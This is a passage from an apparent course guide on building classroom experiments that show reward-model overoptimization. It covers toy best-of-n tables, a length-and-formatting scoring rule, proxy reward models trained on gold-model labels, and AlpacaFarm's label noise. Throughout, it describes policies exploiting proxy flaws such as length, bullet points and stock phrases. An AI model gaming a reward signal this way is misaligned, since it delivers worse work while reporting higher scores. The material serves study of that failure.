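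A rare flaw is probably the most useful version for teaching, because Gao and colleagues think something similar happened in their experiment, where optimization reached responses unlike the proxy's training data. In the normal simulation with equal variances of 1, for example, 1 per cent of responses could have a flaw that gives them a gold reward of −1 and a higher proxy reward than any unflawed response in the pool.

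| n | Mean gold reward, noise only | Chance that the pool has a flawed response | Mean gold reward with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 0.92 | −0.77 |

A flaw with frequency δ has little effect on the mean gold reward until n approaches 1/δ. At n = 256, a flaw in one response out of 10,000 can change the mean gold reward by at most 2.6 per cent of the full range of rewards. An instructor can use this to place the drop in gold reward within the range of n tested. For the same reason, a curve that rises all the way to n = 256 may still fall by n = 10,000.

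### Five responses and two proxies

A slightly larger table shows that the shape of the curve depends on which responses the proxy overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a model with five possible outputs and two alternative proxies, and computes everything exactly.

| Output | Probability | Gold reward | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
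| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The mean gold reward starts at 0.3085. Proxy 1 overrates the two rarest outputs, and best-of-n produces the usual rise and fall. The gold reward peaks at 0.680 at n = 8, then drops towards 0.100 as best-of-n selects output e more often. Proxy 2 is exact on b, d and e and slightly low on c, but it badly overrates a, the most common output and the worst. The gold reward therefore drops immediately, to 0.179 at n = 2 and 0.051 at n = 4. A student who sees the gold reward fall from the start with real data may have a sign error, but a proxy that overrates a common response has the same effect.

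Wahi also tries two other ways of optimizing. One reweights each output's probability in proportion to exp(λ × proxy reward), which is the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of strength 1/λ. Under Proxy 1, its gold reward peaks at about 0.666 and falls to 0.398 at λ = 20. The other method, a stand-in for rewriting a prompt, can shift probability only a limited amount along one fixed direction. That limit protects the gold reward under Proxy 1, where it ends at 0.603, but under Proxy 2 it ends at 0.042 because the bad output was easy to reach from the start.

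Another example in the paper suits a class that is about to plot results against KL distance. Three outputs are equally likely and all have a gold reward of 0, but the proxy gives the second one a reward of 1, so the proxy–gold gap starts at 0.33. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 moves the policy 0.280 nats and shrinks the gap to 0.15. Changing them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 moves it only 0.013 nats but widens the gap to 0.40. The gap here depends more on which outputs gain probability than on the KL distance.

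Students can learn the whole mechanism from paper models like these in about an hour, but not where a proxy's mistakes come from, because whoever wrote the exercise entered the mistakes in the table by hand.

### A hopping robot

Robot simulators come with exact reward functions, so a class can train a real proxy reward model and still know the true reward. The third assignment in Stanford's reinforcement learning course, *CS 234* (2025), uses the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Students first train policies with PPO on the original reward, using three random seeds with early termination and three without. Each run can take up to 90 minutes, so all six could take nine hours on one machine.

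The students then receive a dataset of paired eight-second clips with a label for the preferred clip in each pair. They watch five pairs, note whether they agree with the labels, and write code to fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then train new policies on the learned reward, again with three seeds, plot the learned and original rewards during training, and answer the question "Do the two correlate?" Finally, they watch a video of the result.

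This is close to a full overoptimization exercise. The proxy is a trained network with errors of its own, the policy learns, and nobody has to pay for judgements. Students also see how the policy behaves, which a table of rewards cannot show.

But the question about correlation may cause students to miss the main effect. In the three-response example, the proxy and gold rewards rise together until n = 4 and then move in opposite directions, so a single correlation over the whole run would mix the two phases. It would be better to ask at which training step the original reward peaked and what the learned reward did afterwards. The assignment also doesn't ask for the KL distance or for runs long enough to go past a peak in the original reward.

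The labels are another weak point. The assignment refers to "whoever ranked the trajectories" and doesn't state that the rankings came from the original reward. If a person ranked them, the two lines could separate because that person's preferences differed from the original reward, even if the proxy learned its labels perfectly. Relabelling the clips with the original reward would rule out this explanation.

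One written question is whether enough comparisons would recover the original reward function. They would not recover it exactly, because adding the same constant to the reward at every time step changes no comparison between clips of equal length. Such a constant doesn't change which response best-of-n selects when each response gets a single reward, but it can change what the policy learns in the Hopper. With early termination, an episode ends when the robot leaves its "healthy" states, so a positive constant gives the robot more reward for every extra step it stays up.

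### A reward with a planted flaw

The quickest exercise with a language model replaces the trained proxy with a bad scoring rule written by hand. WalkingLabs' *Extended Practice*, a chapter of an online reinforcement learning course, has one in about a dozen lines of code. A response earns a point for every 100 characters, half a point for a list, half a point for bold type, and 0.3 for each stock phrase such as "Hope this helps". The rule was meant to reward detailed, structured and polite answers.

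The chapter tests the rule on a request to explain PPO's KL penalty in one sentence. A correct one-sentence answer has 123 characters and scores 1.23. An uninformative answer with three bold bullet points and three stock phrases scores 3.55. (The chapter prints 0.32 and 2.35, which do not follow from its code, though the order is the same.) The chapter suggests using a small chat model, 50 to 200 prompts and short responses, and advises students to track response length, repeated phrases and KL distance along with the reward. Its sample training log is only an illustration and is unsuitable for checking students' results, because the last row pairs a length of 760 with a reward of 4.0, when 760 characters would score 7.6 for length alone.

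This version has a proxy but no gold reward, since the chapter relies on people reading samples. To plot the gold reward too, an instructor has to add an exact rule, for example by writing prompts that require one sentence containing certain facts and having a program check for them.

The planted feature also has to be correlated with low quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models a faulty reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature, and derives the effect of training on that reward with a KL penalty. The resulting formula has an extra factor that depends on how the spurious feature varies among responses of a given quality. If good and bad responses have the feature equally often and to the same degree, that factor is constant, and quality still rises, but more slowly. A bonus for bold type will therefore not make the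 gold score fall if the model uses bold type as often in good answers as in bad ones.

This exercise teaches students to read the highest-scoring responses and not just the reward curve. They can also run the scoring rule on a few dozen saved responses before training anything, and predict what the policy will exploit. But since the flaw is planted, the exercise shows only that optimization finds it. It can't show that a proxy trained on correct labels will also have errors, or that more comparisons and a larger proxy reduce them. The published curves are mostly about these two points. The exercise also makes the repair look easy, because a student who knows that length earns points can delete one line of the scoring rule, which isn't possible with a learned reward model.

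With a small change, the proxy can learn its flaw from data instead of having it planted, and the gold reward stays exact. Gao and colleagues describe a proxy that learns that longer is always better because longer answers win throughout its training data. A class can reproduce this with a gold reward that rises with length up to 100 words and then falls, and a reference policy whose responses average 60 words with a standard deviation of 20. Only about 2 per cent of responses pass 100 words, so a simple proxy fitted to random pairs will learn to prefer length even though every label is correct. If lengths are roughly normal, the longest of 16 responses averages about 95 words and the longest of 256 about 117, so the gold reward peaks at an n of around 30. The instructor has chosen a proxy too simple for the gold rule, but students can then give it more capacity and more long examples and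 watch the peak move.

### Mathematics problems with an answer key

Mathematics offers a realistic task with a gold reward that is easy to compute. A weak language model writes many solutions to each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the key. Students train a classifier on some of the problems to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. On each remaining problem, they keep the solution the classifier rates highest out of n, then plot the share of correct answers against n. The classifier serves as the proxy reward, and its flaws arise from training. The gold reward doesn't depend on another model's output, and the vertical axis is easy to understand.

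The risk in these exercises is that the true reward never falls. Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 solutions to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school word problems (GSM8K), and scored them with four open reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none of the eight curves showed a statistically supported fall. The largest drop from peak to end was 0.7 percentage points, far too small for a class to detect. A class that downloads a good reward model will probably see the true reward rise and then level off.

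Hiding information from the proxy can produce a fall. When the researchers hid the questions and showed the reward models only the answers, one model's curve on the competition problems peaked at n = 4 and lost 6 percentage points by n = 256. When they instead kept the normal chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder, the fall was no longer statistically supported. The answer-only version had also presented the answer as if a user had written it, and that change of format may have caused much of the fall. An instructor who uses this method should include the placeholder version as a control.

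A deliberately misaligned reward is another option. Let w be the classifier's score and c be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and select by

(1 − ε)w − εc

With ε = 0 this is the ordinary exercise. With a small positive ε, an incorrect solution beats a correct one whenever their classifier scores differ by less than ε/(1 − ε). Large pools contain many near-ties at the top, so students can see the share of correct answers drop sharply while the classifier's average score barely moves. However, this flaw is again planted, and is deliberately harmful. It also breaks the rule that the gold reward must stay out of the selection step, so the results should go on a separate plot from those of the unmodified classifier.

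An answer key used as the gold reward can't distinguish a clear proof from a lucky guess, so students learn little from the exercise about open-ended answers, where reward models are misled mostly by length and tone. The key is also only as exact as the program that reads the answers. If the program accepts 1/2 but rejects 0.5, some of the measured errors come from the program.

Programming problems with automatic tests may be a better choice for a class that wants to show the true reward falling without building a weak proxy. Gui and colleagues also examined 13 existing reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average, and all six were on the programming task. With one 7-billion-parameter model, performance peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 6 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, including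 one with 340 billion parameters, performance fell from the first extra sample. The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13 per cent longer than other wrong programs and were more likely to parse without errors and to include a description of what the function does, although nobody had designed the reward models to prefer polished code.

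## Using a larger reward model as the gold labeller and training the proxy

Most requests to a chat model, such as those for travel advice or cover letters, have no answer key. To study overoptimization on these requests, a class needs a gold reward that can score any response, and a large reward model can do that. A proxy trained on its labels makes mistakes that nobody deliberately built in, and students can try to reduce them with more comparisons or a larger proxy.

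Aouad and colleagues describe a recent setup in enough detail to copy. Their prompts are opening messages from English conversations on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. About a third of the prompts concern coding. The policy and the proxies are open models from the Qwen3 family. The right-hand column gives a version of the setup for one graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

| | Aouad and colleagues | One class GPU |
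|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | An instruction-tuned model of 1 to 2 billion parameters |
| Gold model | Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | An open reward model of about 8 billion parameters |
| Proxy | Qwen3 base models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters | The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model |
| Training data | Up to 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs each | 5,000 prompts with 2 pairs each |
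| Validation data | 64 prompts, 512 pairs | 500 prompts with 1 pair each |
| Test data | 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each | 100 prompts with 256 or 1,024 responses each |

### Choosing the three models

The policy has to give varied answers, because best-of-n sampling makes little difference when the answers are nearly the same. Policy size hardly moved the gold peak in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so a class can use a small policy and keep its memory for the gold model. Starting from an instruction-tuned model also saves a training stage.

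The gold model should be much larger than the proxy, so that the gap between them is large enough to be worth measuring. In the 2026 experiment, the gold model was 17 to 117 times the size of the proxies. An 8-billion-parameter gold model with a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy gives a ratio of about 13. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a large gold model because real human preferences are also too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

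The gold model defines quality in the experiment, so it doesn't strictly need a high score on any benchmark. But if it overrates formatting as much as the proxy does, the gold line won't fall when best-of-n starts to select bullet points and bold type. The "hard" subset of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, checks for this bias by pairing a plain correct response with a wrong one that is longer or more heavily formatted. According to NVIDIA (2025), its Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scores the correct response higher in only 48.0 per cent of these pairs, while the 3.3 version used by Aouad and colleagues does so in 71.1 per cent.

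The proxy should start as a base model rather than an already trained reward model. A downloaded reward model retains preferences learned from its earlier labels, so students could no longer attribute its errors to the data they gave it.

### Splitting the prompts and sampling pairs

Students should divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets before generating any responses. If they divide the pairs instead, responses to the same prompt end up in both the training and held-out sets, and the proxy can score well on held-out pairs by memorizing which facts or opening lines won for that prompt. Near-duplicate prompts in different sets cause the same problem.

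The policy then writes the responses. Aouad and colleagues sample at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens. Other settings are legitimate, since the reference policy is the model together with its sampling settings, but the training pairs and test responses have to use the same ones. Otherwise the proxy will score kinds of responses it wasn't trained on, even at n = 1. The researchers allow up to 1,024 new tokens. A class that cuts this to 256 to save time should use prompts that ask for short answers, or the gold model will mostly reward responses for finishing before the limit.

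For each prompt, the researchers divide 600 responses into 300 pairs with no response in common, and they exclude pairs of identical responses. Overlapping pairs would give more comparisons for the same number of gold scores, since four responses make six overlapping pairs but only two separate ones. However, the six overlapping pairs carry less information than six separate pairs would, because some of the orderings follow from the others.

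It is less clear how to spread a fixed number of comparisons over prompts. The researchers kept 300 comparisons per prompt and added prompts, so their smallest dataset of 600 comparisons covers two prompts. At that ratio, 10,000 comparisons would cover 33 prompts. Using the same 10,000 comparisons on 5,000 prompts, with two for each, would probably teach a proxy more about good answers in general, but the experiment did not test this.

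### Labelling with the gold model

The gold model scores both responses in a pair, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred response. Students should save the scores as well as the labels, because they will need the scores to set a common scale and can later use them to draw noisy labels.

Exact ties between scores are surprisingly common because large reward models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so two similar responses can easily get the same score. Aouad and colleagues break ties at random. A class could also drop the tied pairs or compute the model's last layer in 32-bit precision.

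Gold scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, as NVIDIA warns in its model card for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. In one published example, the model scores the right answer to "What is 1+1?" at −3.28 and the answer "1+1=3" at −4.28. Stanford's *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, the handout for a 2025 course project, reports that the same model scores a friendly answer about sights in Paris at −19.875. Comparing scores across these prompts would place the wrong sum more than 15 points above the travel advice.

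The Bradley–Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can end up with its own arbitrary offset.

Students can safely compare averages over a fixed set of prompts, because each prompt's offset adds the same amount to the average at every n and cancels when they subtract the mean at n = 1. A single scatter plot or correlation that pools responses to different prompts is unreliable, since the offsets may account for most of the pattern.

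### Training the proxy and checking it

The proxy's score has to come from the last token that isn't padding. Reading it from the padding is an easy mistake, and it can leave the proxy's accuracy close to chance. Aouad and colleagues train all the parameters for one pass with AdamW at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Rates from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ worked in their preliminary runs, so a class shouldn't need much tuning. A class that does tune should choose by validation loss, never by the gold reward after best-of-n.

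The batch size does need changing, because the researchers use 600 comparisons per update, which would give a class with 10,000 comparisons only 17 updates. Batches of 64 would give about 156. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* provides a ready-made script for Bradley–Terry training, with an example for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

With a constant learning rate, one training run gives a class a series of proxies trained on more and more data. A checkpoint saved after 4,000 comparisons is the same proxy that a separate run on those 4,000 would produce. This isn't true if the rate decays to zero, because the result then depends on the planned length of the run. With full training, memory limits the proxy's size. The weights, gradients and optimizer state take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 10 GB for a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and 27 GB for one with 1.7 billion.

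Next comes accuracy on the validation pairs. It should be clearly above 50 per cent, which may require a few thousand comparisons, but it needn't be high. The proxies that Coste and colleagues trained reached 60 to 75 per cent. With 500 pairs, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. If both scores are roughly normal within each prompt, students can convert accuracy into the correlation ρ between proxy and gold reward:

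accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 60 per cent then means a correlation of 0.31, and 75 per cent means 0.71.

Students should also work out how often the gold model prefers the longer response. If always choosing the longer response gives 64 per cent accuracy and the proxy gives 65, the proxy may have learned little except length. That would be a poor result for a product, but in coursework it gives students a prediction to test, that best-of-n will select longer answers as n increases.

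### Putting both scores on one scale

Students first subtract each prompt's mean score over its whole pool of test responses, separately for proxy and gold, so that both scores have the same zero. They then set the unit by dividing the gold scores by their standard deviation within prompts. This standard deviation must be calculated after the subtraction, because differences between prompt means would otherwise inflate it and make the gold line look flatter than it should.

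The proxy's unit is a choice. Aouad and colleagues divide each proxy's scores by that proxy's own standard deviation, which is simple but opens a gap between the proxy and gold lines even when gold reward never falls. For example, suppose both scores are normal and their correlation is 0.6. At n = 64, the selected response is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in proxy reward but only 1.4 (0.6 × 2.3) in gold reward, a gap of 0.9.

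It is better to rescale the proxy so that it predicts gold reward correctly for ordinary responses. For each validation pair, students take the difference in proxy score, Δp, and the difference in scaled gold score, Δg, and compute

b = (sum of Δp × Δg) / (sum of Δp²)

Students multiply all the proxy scores by b. In the example, both lines would then be at 1.4. If a gap opens on this scale, best-of-n has reached responses for which the usual relation between proxy and gold no longer holds. The recalibration by Gao and colleagues serves the same purpose but matches win probabilities instead of score differences. Students should compute b once, from validation prompts, because recomputing it at every n would hide the gap they want to measure.

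### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

In their main experiment, Aouad and colleagues measured how the peak gold gain changes with the number of labelled comparisons used to train the proxy. They ran best-of-n on ten 0.6-billion-parameter proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, going up to n = 8,192, a KL distance of about 8 nats. They recorded the highest mean gold gain for each proxy and fitted the ten peaks with a + b × f(M), where M is the number of comparisons, using four different functions for f.

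| f(M) | R², 0.6-billion-parameter proxy |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The square root of log M also fitted best for the two larger proxies, with an R² of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion. Statistical tests favoured it over log M for both. The tests found no difference for the smallest proxy, and log M fitted that proxy slightly better when the labels were noisy.

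The near-tie is expected because the square root function is almost straight over this range, where log M goes from 6.4 to 12.6. A straight line through the two ends differs from the curve by at most 4 per cent of the total rise, so a class experiment is unlikely to distinguish the two shapes.

A class can take advantage of the slow growth. On the fitted curve, going from 600 to 10,000 comparisons gives half of the rise between 600 and 300,000.

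The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of more comparisons alone, because the number of prompts and training updates also grew. The proxy with 600 comparisons was trained on two prompts with a single update, and the one with 300,000 was trained on 1,000 prompts with 500 updates. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts or from longer training. The peak used in the fit is also only the highest gold reward up to n = 8,192, so it would be too low for a proxy whose gold reward was still rising there.

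### Why a logarithm appears

The researchers derive the shape from a simple model. Each response's gold reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of responses are admissible answers. The policy's gain is the expected gold reward of the response it chooses minus the average gold reward.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. Even if the policy knew the compared responses perfectly, it could do no better than pick the best admissible one, and on average at most 2pM of them are admissible.

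Let Z be the largest gain among these candidates, or zero if all the gains are negative. For any positive t, the quantity e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × gain) over the candidates. For a normal distribution each of those terms averages e^(t²σ²/2), so

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2)

The average of tZ can't exceed the logarithm of the left-hand side (Jensen's inequality). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

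E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, which leaves

gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The KL distance sets a separate ceiling of σ√(2 × KL), which is linear in d and which Mroueh also derived. The lower ceiling applies. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. If annotators compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, the labels rank the whole set, and the policy can choose the best admissible response. When M and the KL budget are large, this gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling.

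The model's rule of thumb is to let the KL distance grow like log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, where the KL distance is close to log n − 1, this means raising n roughly in proportion to M. The value of p is unknown for real prompts, so a class can't use the rule to choose a specific n.

The model also doesn't explain why the gold line falls. The proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward given the labels, so the responses it selects are on average exactly as good as predicted. With this proxy, gold reward would level off past the ceiling. The fall in real experiments must come from proxies worse than this ideal. Real gold scores also aren't quite normally distributed. For all four prompts the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail on the low side.

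### Turning a Stanford project into a gold experiment

Many instructors will find it easier to adapt an existing assignment. In the 2025 default project for CS 224R, a reinforcement learning course at Stanford, students fine-tune the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model on example conversations. They train a Bradley–Terry reward model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and then use reinforcement learning to optimize the fine-tuned model against that reward model. They also implement a method that learns directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

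The judge is Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which students call over the internet. For each test prompt, they score one response from their own model and one from the official instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and count how often theirs scores higher. The expected win rate in the handout is at least 60 per cent.

Although this setup pairs a small trained proxy with a large judge, it is not a gold design, because the judge did not label the training data. GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind UltraFeedback, and NVIDIA trained the judge on human annotations. When the proxy's score rises and the win rate falls, the proxy may have learned its labels badly, or it may have learned them well and GPT-4's ratings may differ from the judge's. The second cause is not negligible, since NVIDIA lists three difficult test sets that treat GPT-4's choices as the truth, and its model's choices differ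 from GPT-4's in 13 to 28 per cent of pairs.

The conversion needs little new code:

1. Keep the UltraFeedback prompts but discard the responses and labels.
2. Have the fine-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter model write two responses to each training prompt.
3. Score both with the 70-billion-parameter judge and mark the higher one as preferred.
4. Train the reward model on these pairs with the code the students have already written.
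5. Optimize against it, and score the results with the same judge on separate prompts.

The mean gold gain should replace the win rate as the main result. A win rate counts a win by 0.1 the same as a win by 10, so it hides part of any decline.

An instructor with time for one more run can have students measure the effect of the mismatch by relabelling UltraFeedback's pairs with the judge, training a second proxy on them, and comparing it with a proxy trained on the original labels. Both proxies are trained on the same prompts and responses, so if their gold curves differ by more than the variation between training runs, the difference comes from the labels.

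### Gold models and hosted services in late 2026

The 100,000 free calls to the judge described in the Stanford handout are no longer available. In b.rajin's thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *“Request More” (+4,000 credits) option on build.nvidia.com*, an employee explains that rate limits have replaced credits and vary by model, and that learning and research count as trial use. NVIDIA doesn't publish the limits, but one user who asked for an increase, in *Request for NVIDIA NIM API Rate Limit Increase (40 → 200 RPM)*, had a limit of 40 requests a minute.

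In mid-2026 NVIDIA still offered the judge as a preview on its *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward* page, but hosted models can disappear. NVIDIA has deprecated an older and larger reward model, and its *nemotron-4-340b-reward* page directs users to another. Since the same gold model has to label the training pairs and judge the final outputs, a withdrawal halfway through a term would ruin the experiment. Students should score everything early and save the results.

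The gold model that Aouad and colleagues used can be downloaded. NVIDIA (2025) trained it on human preferences for 30,799 prompts from the dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) and recommends at least two graphics cards with 80 GB each. Featherless hosts a copy at $2.60 per million input tokens (*nvidia/Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, 2025). An instructor should check that this copy returns rewards before relying on it, because Featherless lists the model under text generation. The reward is the raw number that the model assigns to one particular token at the first output position, and a text-only response would not include it. The hosted copy also runs at 8-bit precision, so its scores may differ a little from the original's, and students shouldn't mix the two.

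For a single 24 GB card, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is a good choice. It takes about 16 GB at 16-bit precision and scores 92.8 per cent on RM-Bench, well above the 79.9 per cent of the 70-billion-parameter model in the 2026 experiment. It is built on Llama rather than Qwen, which makes it less likely to share the proxy's mistakes. Instructors can compare newer candidates using *RewardBench 2*, which the ICLR 2026 conference programme lists as *RewardEval*. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

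Classes without a graphics card can rent hardware for the training as well. *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* (2026) has students run a similar pipeline on a model of about 1 billion parameters through Tinker, a hosted training service. An instructor training the proxy this way would need to check that Tinker supports models that output a single score.

### A budget for one GPU

The estimates below are for the class version of the recipe, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They assume 100-token prompts, 200-token responses, a policy that generates 3,000 tokens a second in total across many parallel requests, and a GPU that performs 30 trillion useful operations a second. Scoring takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes about six.

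| Step | Sweep to n = 256 | Sweep to n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Write 21,000 training and validation responses | 23 min | 23 min |
| Write the test responses for 100 prompts | 28 min | 114 min |
| Score the training and validation responses with the gold model | 56 min | 56 min |
| Score the test responses with the gold model | 68 min | 273 min |
| Train the proxy | 12 min | 12 min |
| Score validation and test responses with the proxy | 5 min | 21 min |
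| Total | 3.2 hours | 8.3 hours |

The longer sweep fits into one night. As a rough check, Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre card, to generate and score 12.5 million responses. At that rate, the sweep's 123,400 responses would take about 7 hours. Stanford gives each CS 224R student $100 in cloud credit and expects it to buy more than 200 GPU hours, so at that price the night costs around $4. The full 2026 recipe would take far longer. Scoring its 1.6 million responses with a 70-billion-parameter model would take nearly 300 A100 hours if each response and its prompt together average 700 tokens.

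Gold scoring takes up most of the time, and a hosted gold model doesn't necessarily help. At 40 requests a minute, the shorter sweep would need 19 hours of calls and the longer one 51. Featherless would charge about $36 for the shorter sweep and $96 for the longer one. Students can avoid most of the test calls by putting each prompt's responses in one random order and sending the gold model only those that beat every earlier response on proxy reward. In a pool of 256, about six responses do so on average, which cuts 25,600 test calls to around 600. The curve gets noisier because it depends on a single ordering of each pool.

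Sharing the responses and their gold scores saves more GPU time. They don't depend on the proxy, so the instructor can produce them once for everybody. Each student only has to train a proxy and score the shared responses with it, which takes 17 minutes for the shorter sweep and 33 for the longer one. For thirty students with thirty different proxies, the longer sweep would take about 24 GPU hours in total instead of about 250.

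## Using simulated annotators as the source of labels

A gold reward model is consistent, whereas human annotators contradict one another and sometimes themselves. AlpacaFarm, the simulator that Dubois and colleagues released in 2023, uses prompted language models to reproduce both this inconsistency and people's average preferences. In their experiments, the gold score fell when the simulated labels were inconsistent but kept rising when they were consistent.

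### How AlpacaFarm makes its labels

The reference policy is LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. It generates two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators chooses the preferred response in each pair. Five of the annotators run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differ in format, in the number of worked examples and in how many pairs they present at once. One GPT-4 annotator is prompted to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones. All 13 annotators sample at temperature 1, so the same annotator can give different verdicts on the same pair.

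The simulator then flips 25 per cent of the training labels by replacing half of them with coin tosses, half of which match the labels they replace. The pairs labelled by coin toss never need an annotator, so training labels cost half as much as evaluation judgements.

For evaluation, the same pool compares the optimized policy's responses with Davinci003's on 805 instructions, this time without flips. The gold line is the resulting win rate. Flips would turn a true win rate w into 0.25 + 0.5w, which would keep the ranking of two policies the same but make a fall of 4 points look like a fall of 2.

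### How closely the pool matches people

The simulated pool's individual verdicts matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for a held-out crowdworker and 68 per cent for one GPT-4 prompt. The pool's style preferences were also similar to people's. People chose the longer response 62 per cent of the time and the pool 64 per cent. People chose responses with lists 69 per cent of the time and the pool 63 per cent.

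The researchers also trained several methods twice, once with simulated labels and once with human ones, and had the matching kind of annotator judge the results. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without existing models such as GPT-4, for which only the judging differed. The win rates matched less well. PPO scored 46.8 per cent in simulation and 55.1 per cent with people, so a class should trust the simulator's ranking of methods more than its win rates.

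### One consistent annotator produced no fall

The most important result for a class comes from comparing three sources of labels: the crowdworkers, the noisy pool, and a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0. For each source, the researchers trained a proxy, optimized against it with increasing strength, and plotted win rate against proxy reward. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell, as it did with the noisy pool. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not fall, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO, which differs sharply from the human results.

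An instructor who buys labels from one good model at temperature 0, the obvious choice, may therefore get a plot that never turns down. With the noisy pool, best-of-n performed best at around n = 16, which is small enough for a class to run. The size of the fall with human labels is harder to establish. One table in the paper gives a human win rate of 50.7 per cent for best-of-1,024 and another gives 51 per cent for best-of-16, with a standard error of nearly 2 points.

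Dubois and colleagues attribute part of the difference to variability. They measure it by how often one annotation disagrees with the majority of three others on the same pair, and they call this measure variance.

| Source of labels | Variance | Did the win rate fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| Pool of 13 without flips | 0.26 | No |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| Pool of 13 with 25 per cent flips | 0.43 | Yes |

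On this account, inconsistent labels are harder to learn from, so they produce a worse proxy with more errors to exploit. An appendix separates the effects of the flips and the pool. Without flips, the best-of-n win rate kept rising for both the single prompt and the pool. Adding flips to the single prompt seemed to be enough to make the win rate fall, and it fell most with flips and the pool together. The researchers also tried flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 per cent on the pool, and saw overoptimization only at the two highest.

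They chose 25 per cent because it was the lowest rate they tested that produced the effect, so the simulator's fall is not an independent prediction of the human one.

A calculation also suggests that variability can't be the whole explanation. Suppose each annotation differs from the usual verdict with the same probability e, independently of the others. The majority of three then differs with probability m = 3e² − 2e³, and the variance is e(1 − m) + (1 − e)m. The unflipped pool's variance of 0.26 corresponds to e = 0.20. Flipping 25 per cent of labels raises e to 0.35 and the variance to 0.43, which matches the measured value. Flipping 17.5 per cent gives a variance of 0.39, already higher than the crowdworkers' 0.35, yet this amount of flipping did not lower the win rate. Something else about human labels probably contributed, such as which pairs people disagree on or how hard their preferences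 are to learn.

The flips also make the trained policy worse. Human judges preferred the outputs of PPO trained on the noisy pool's labels to those of Davinci003 in 43 per cent of comparisons, slightly less than the 44 per cent for the reference policy. PPO trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50 per cent, and PPO trained on human labels won 55. The consistent annotator is therefore the better choice for training an assistant, but a class needs the label noise to see overoptimization.

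### Why clean labels still gave a turning point in 2022

Gao and colleagues saw clear turning points even though their labels always agreed with the gold reward. The two results are compatible because label noise is only one way to weaken a proxy.

If an unflipped label would favour a response with probability p, flipping at rate ε changes that probability to ε + (1 − 2ε)p. This is above one half whenever p is, so the better response still wins more often, and enough comparisons would reveal the right order. But the distance from one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. To detect a weak pattern in the labels, a proxy then needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. Applied to AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons, this gives:

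| Flip rate | Roughly equivalent number of unflipped comparisons | Fall under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | No |
| 17.5 per cent | 4,200 | No |
| 25 per cent | 2,500 | Yes |
| 35 per cent | 900 | Yes |

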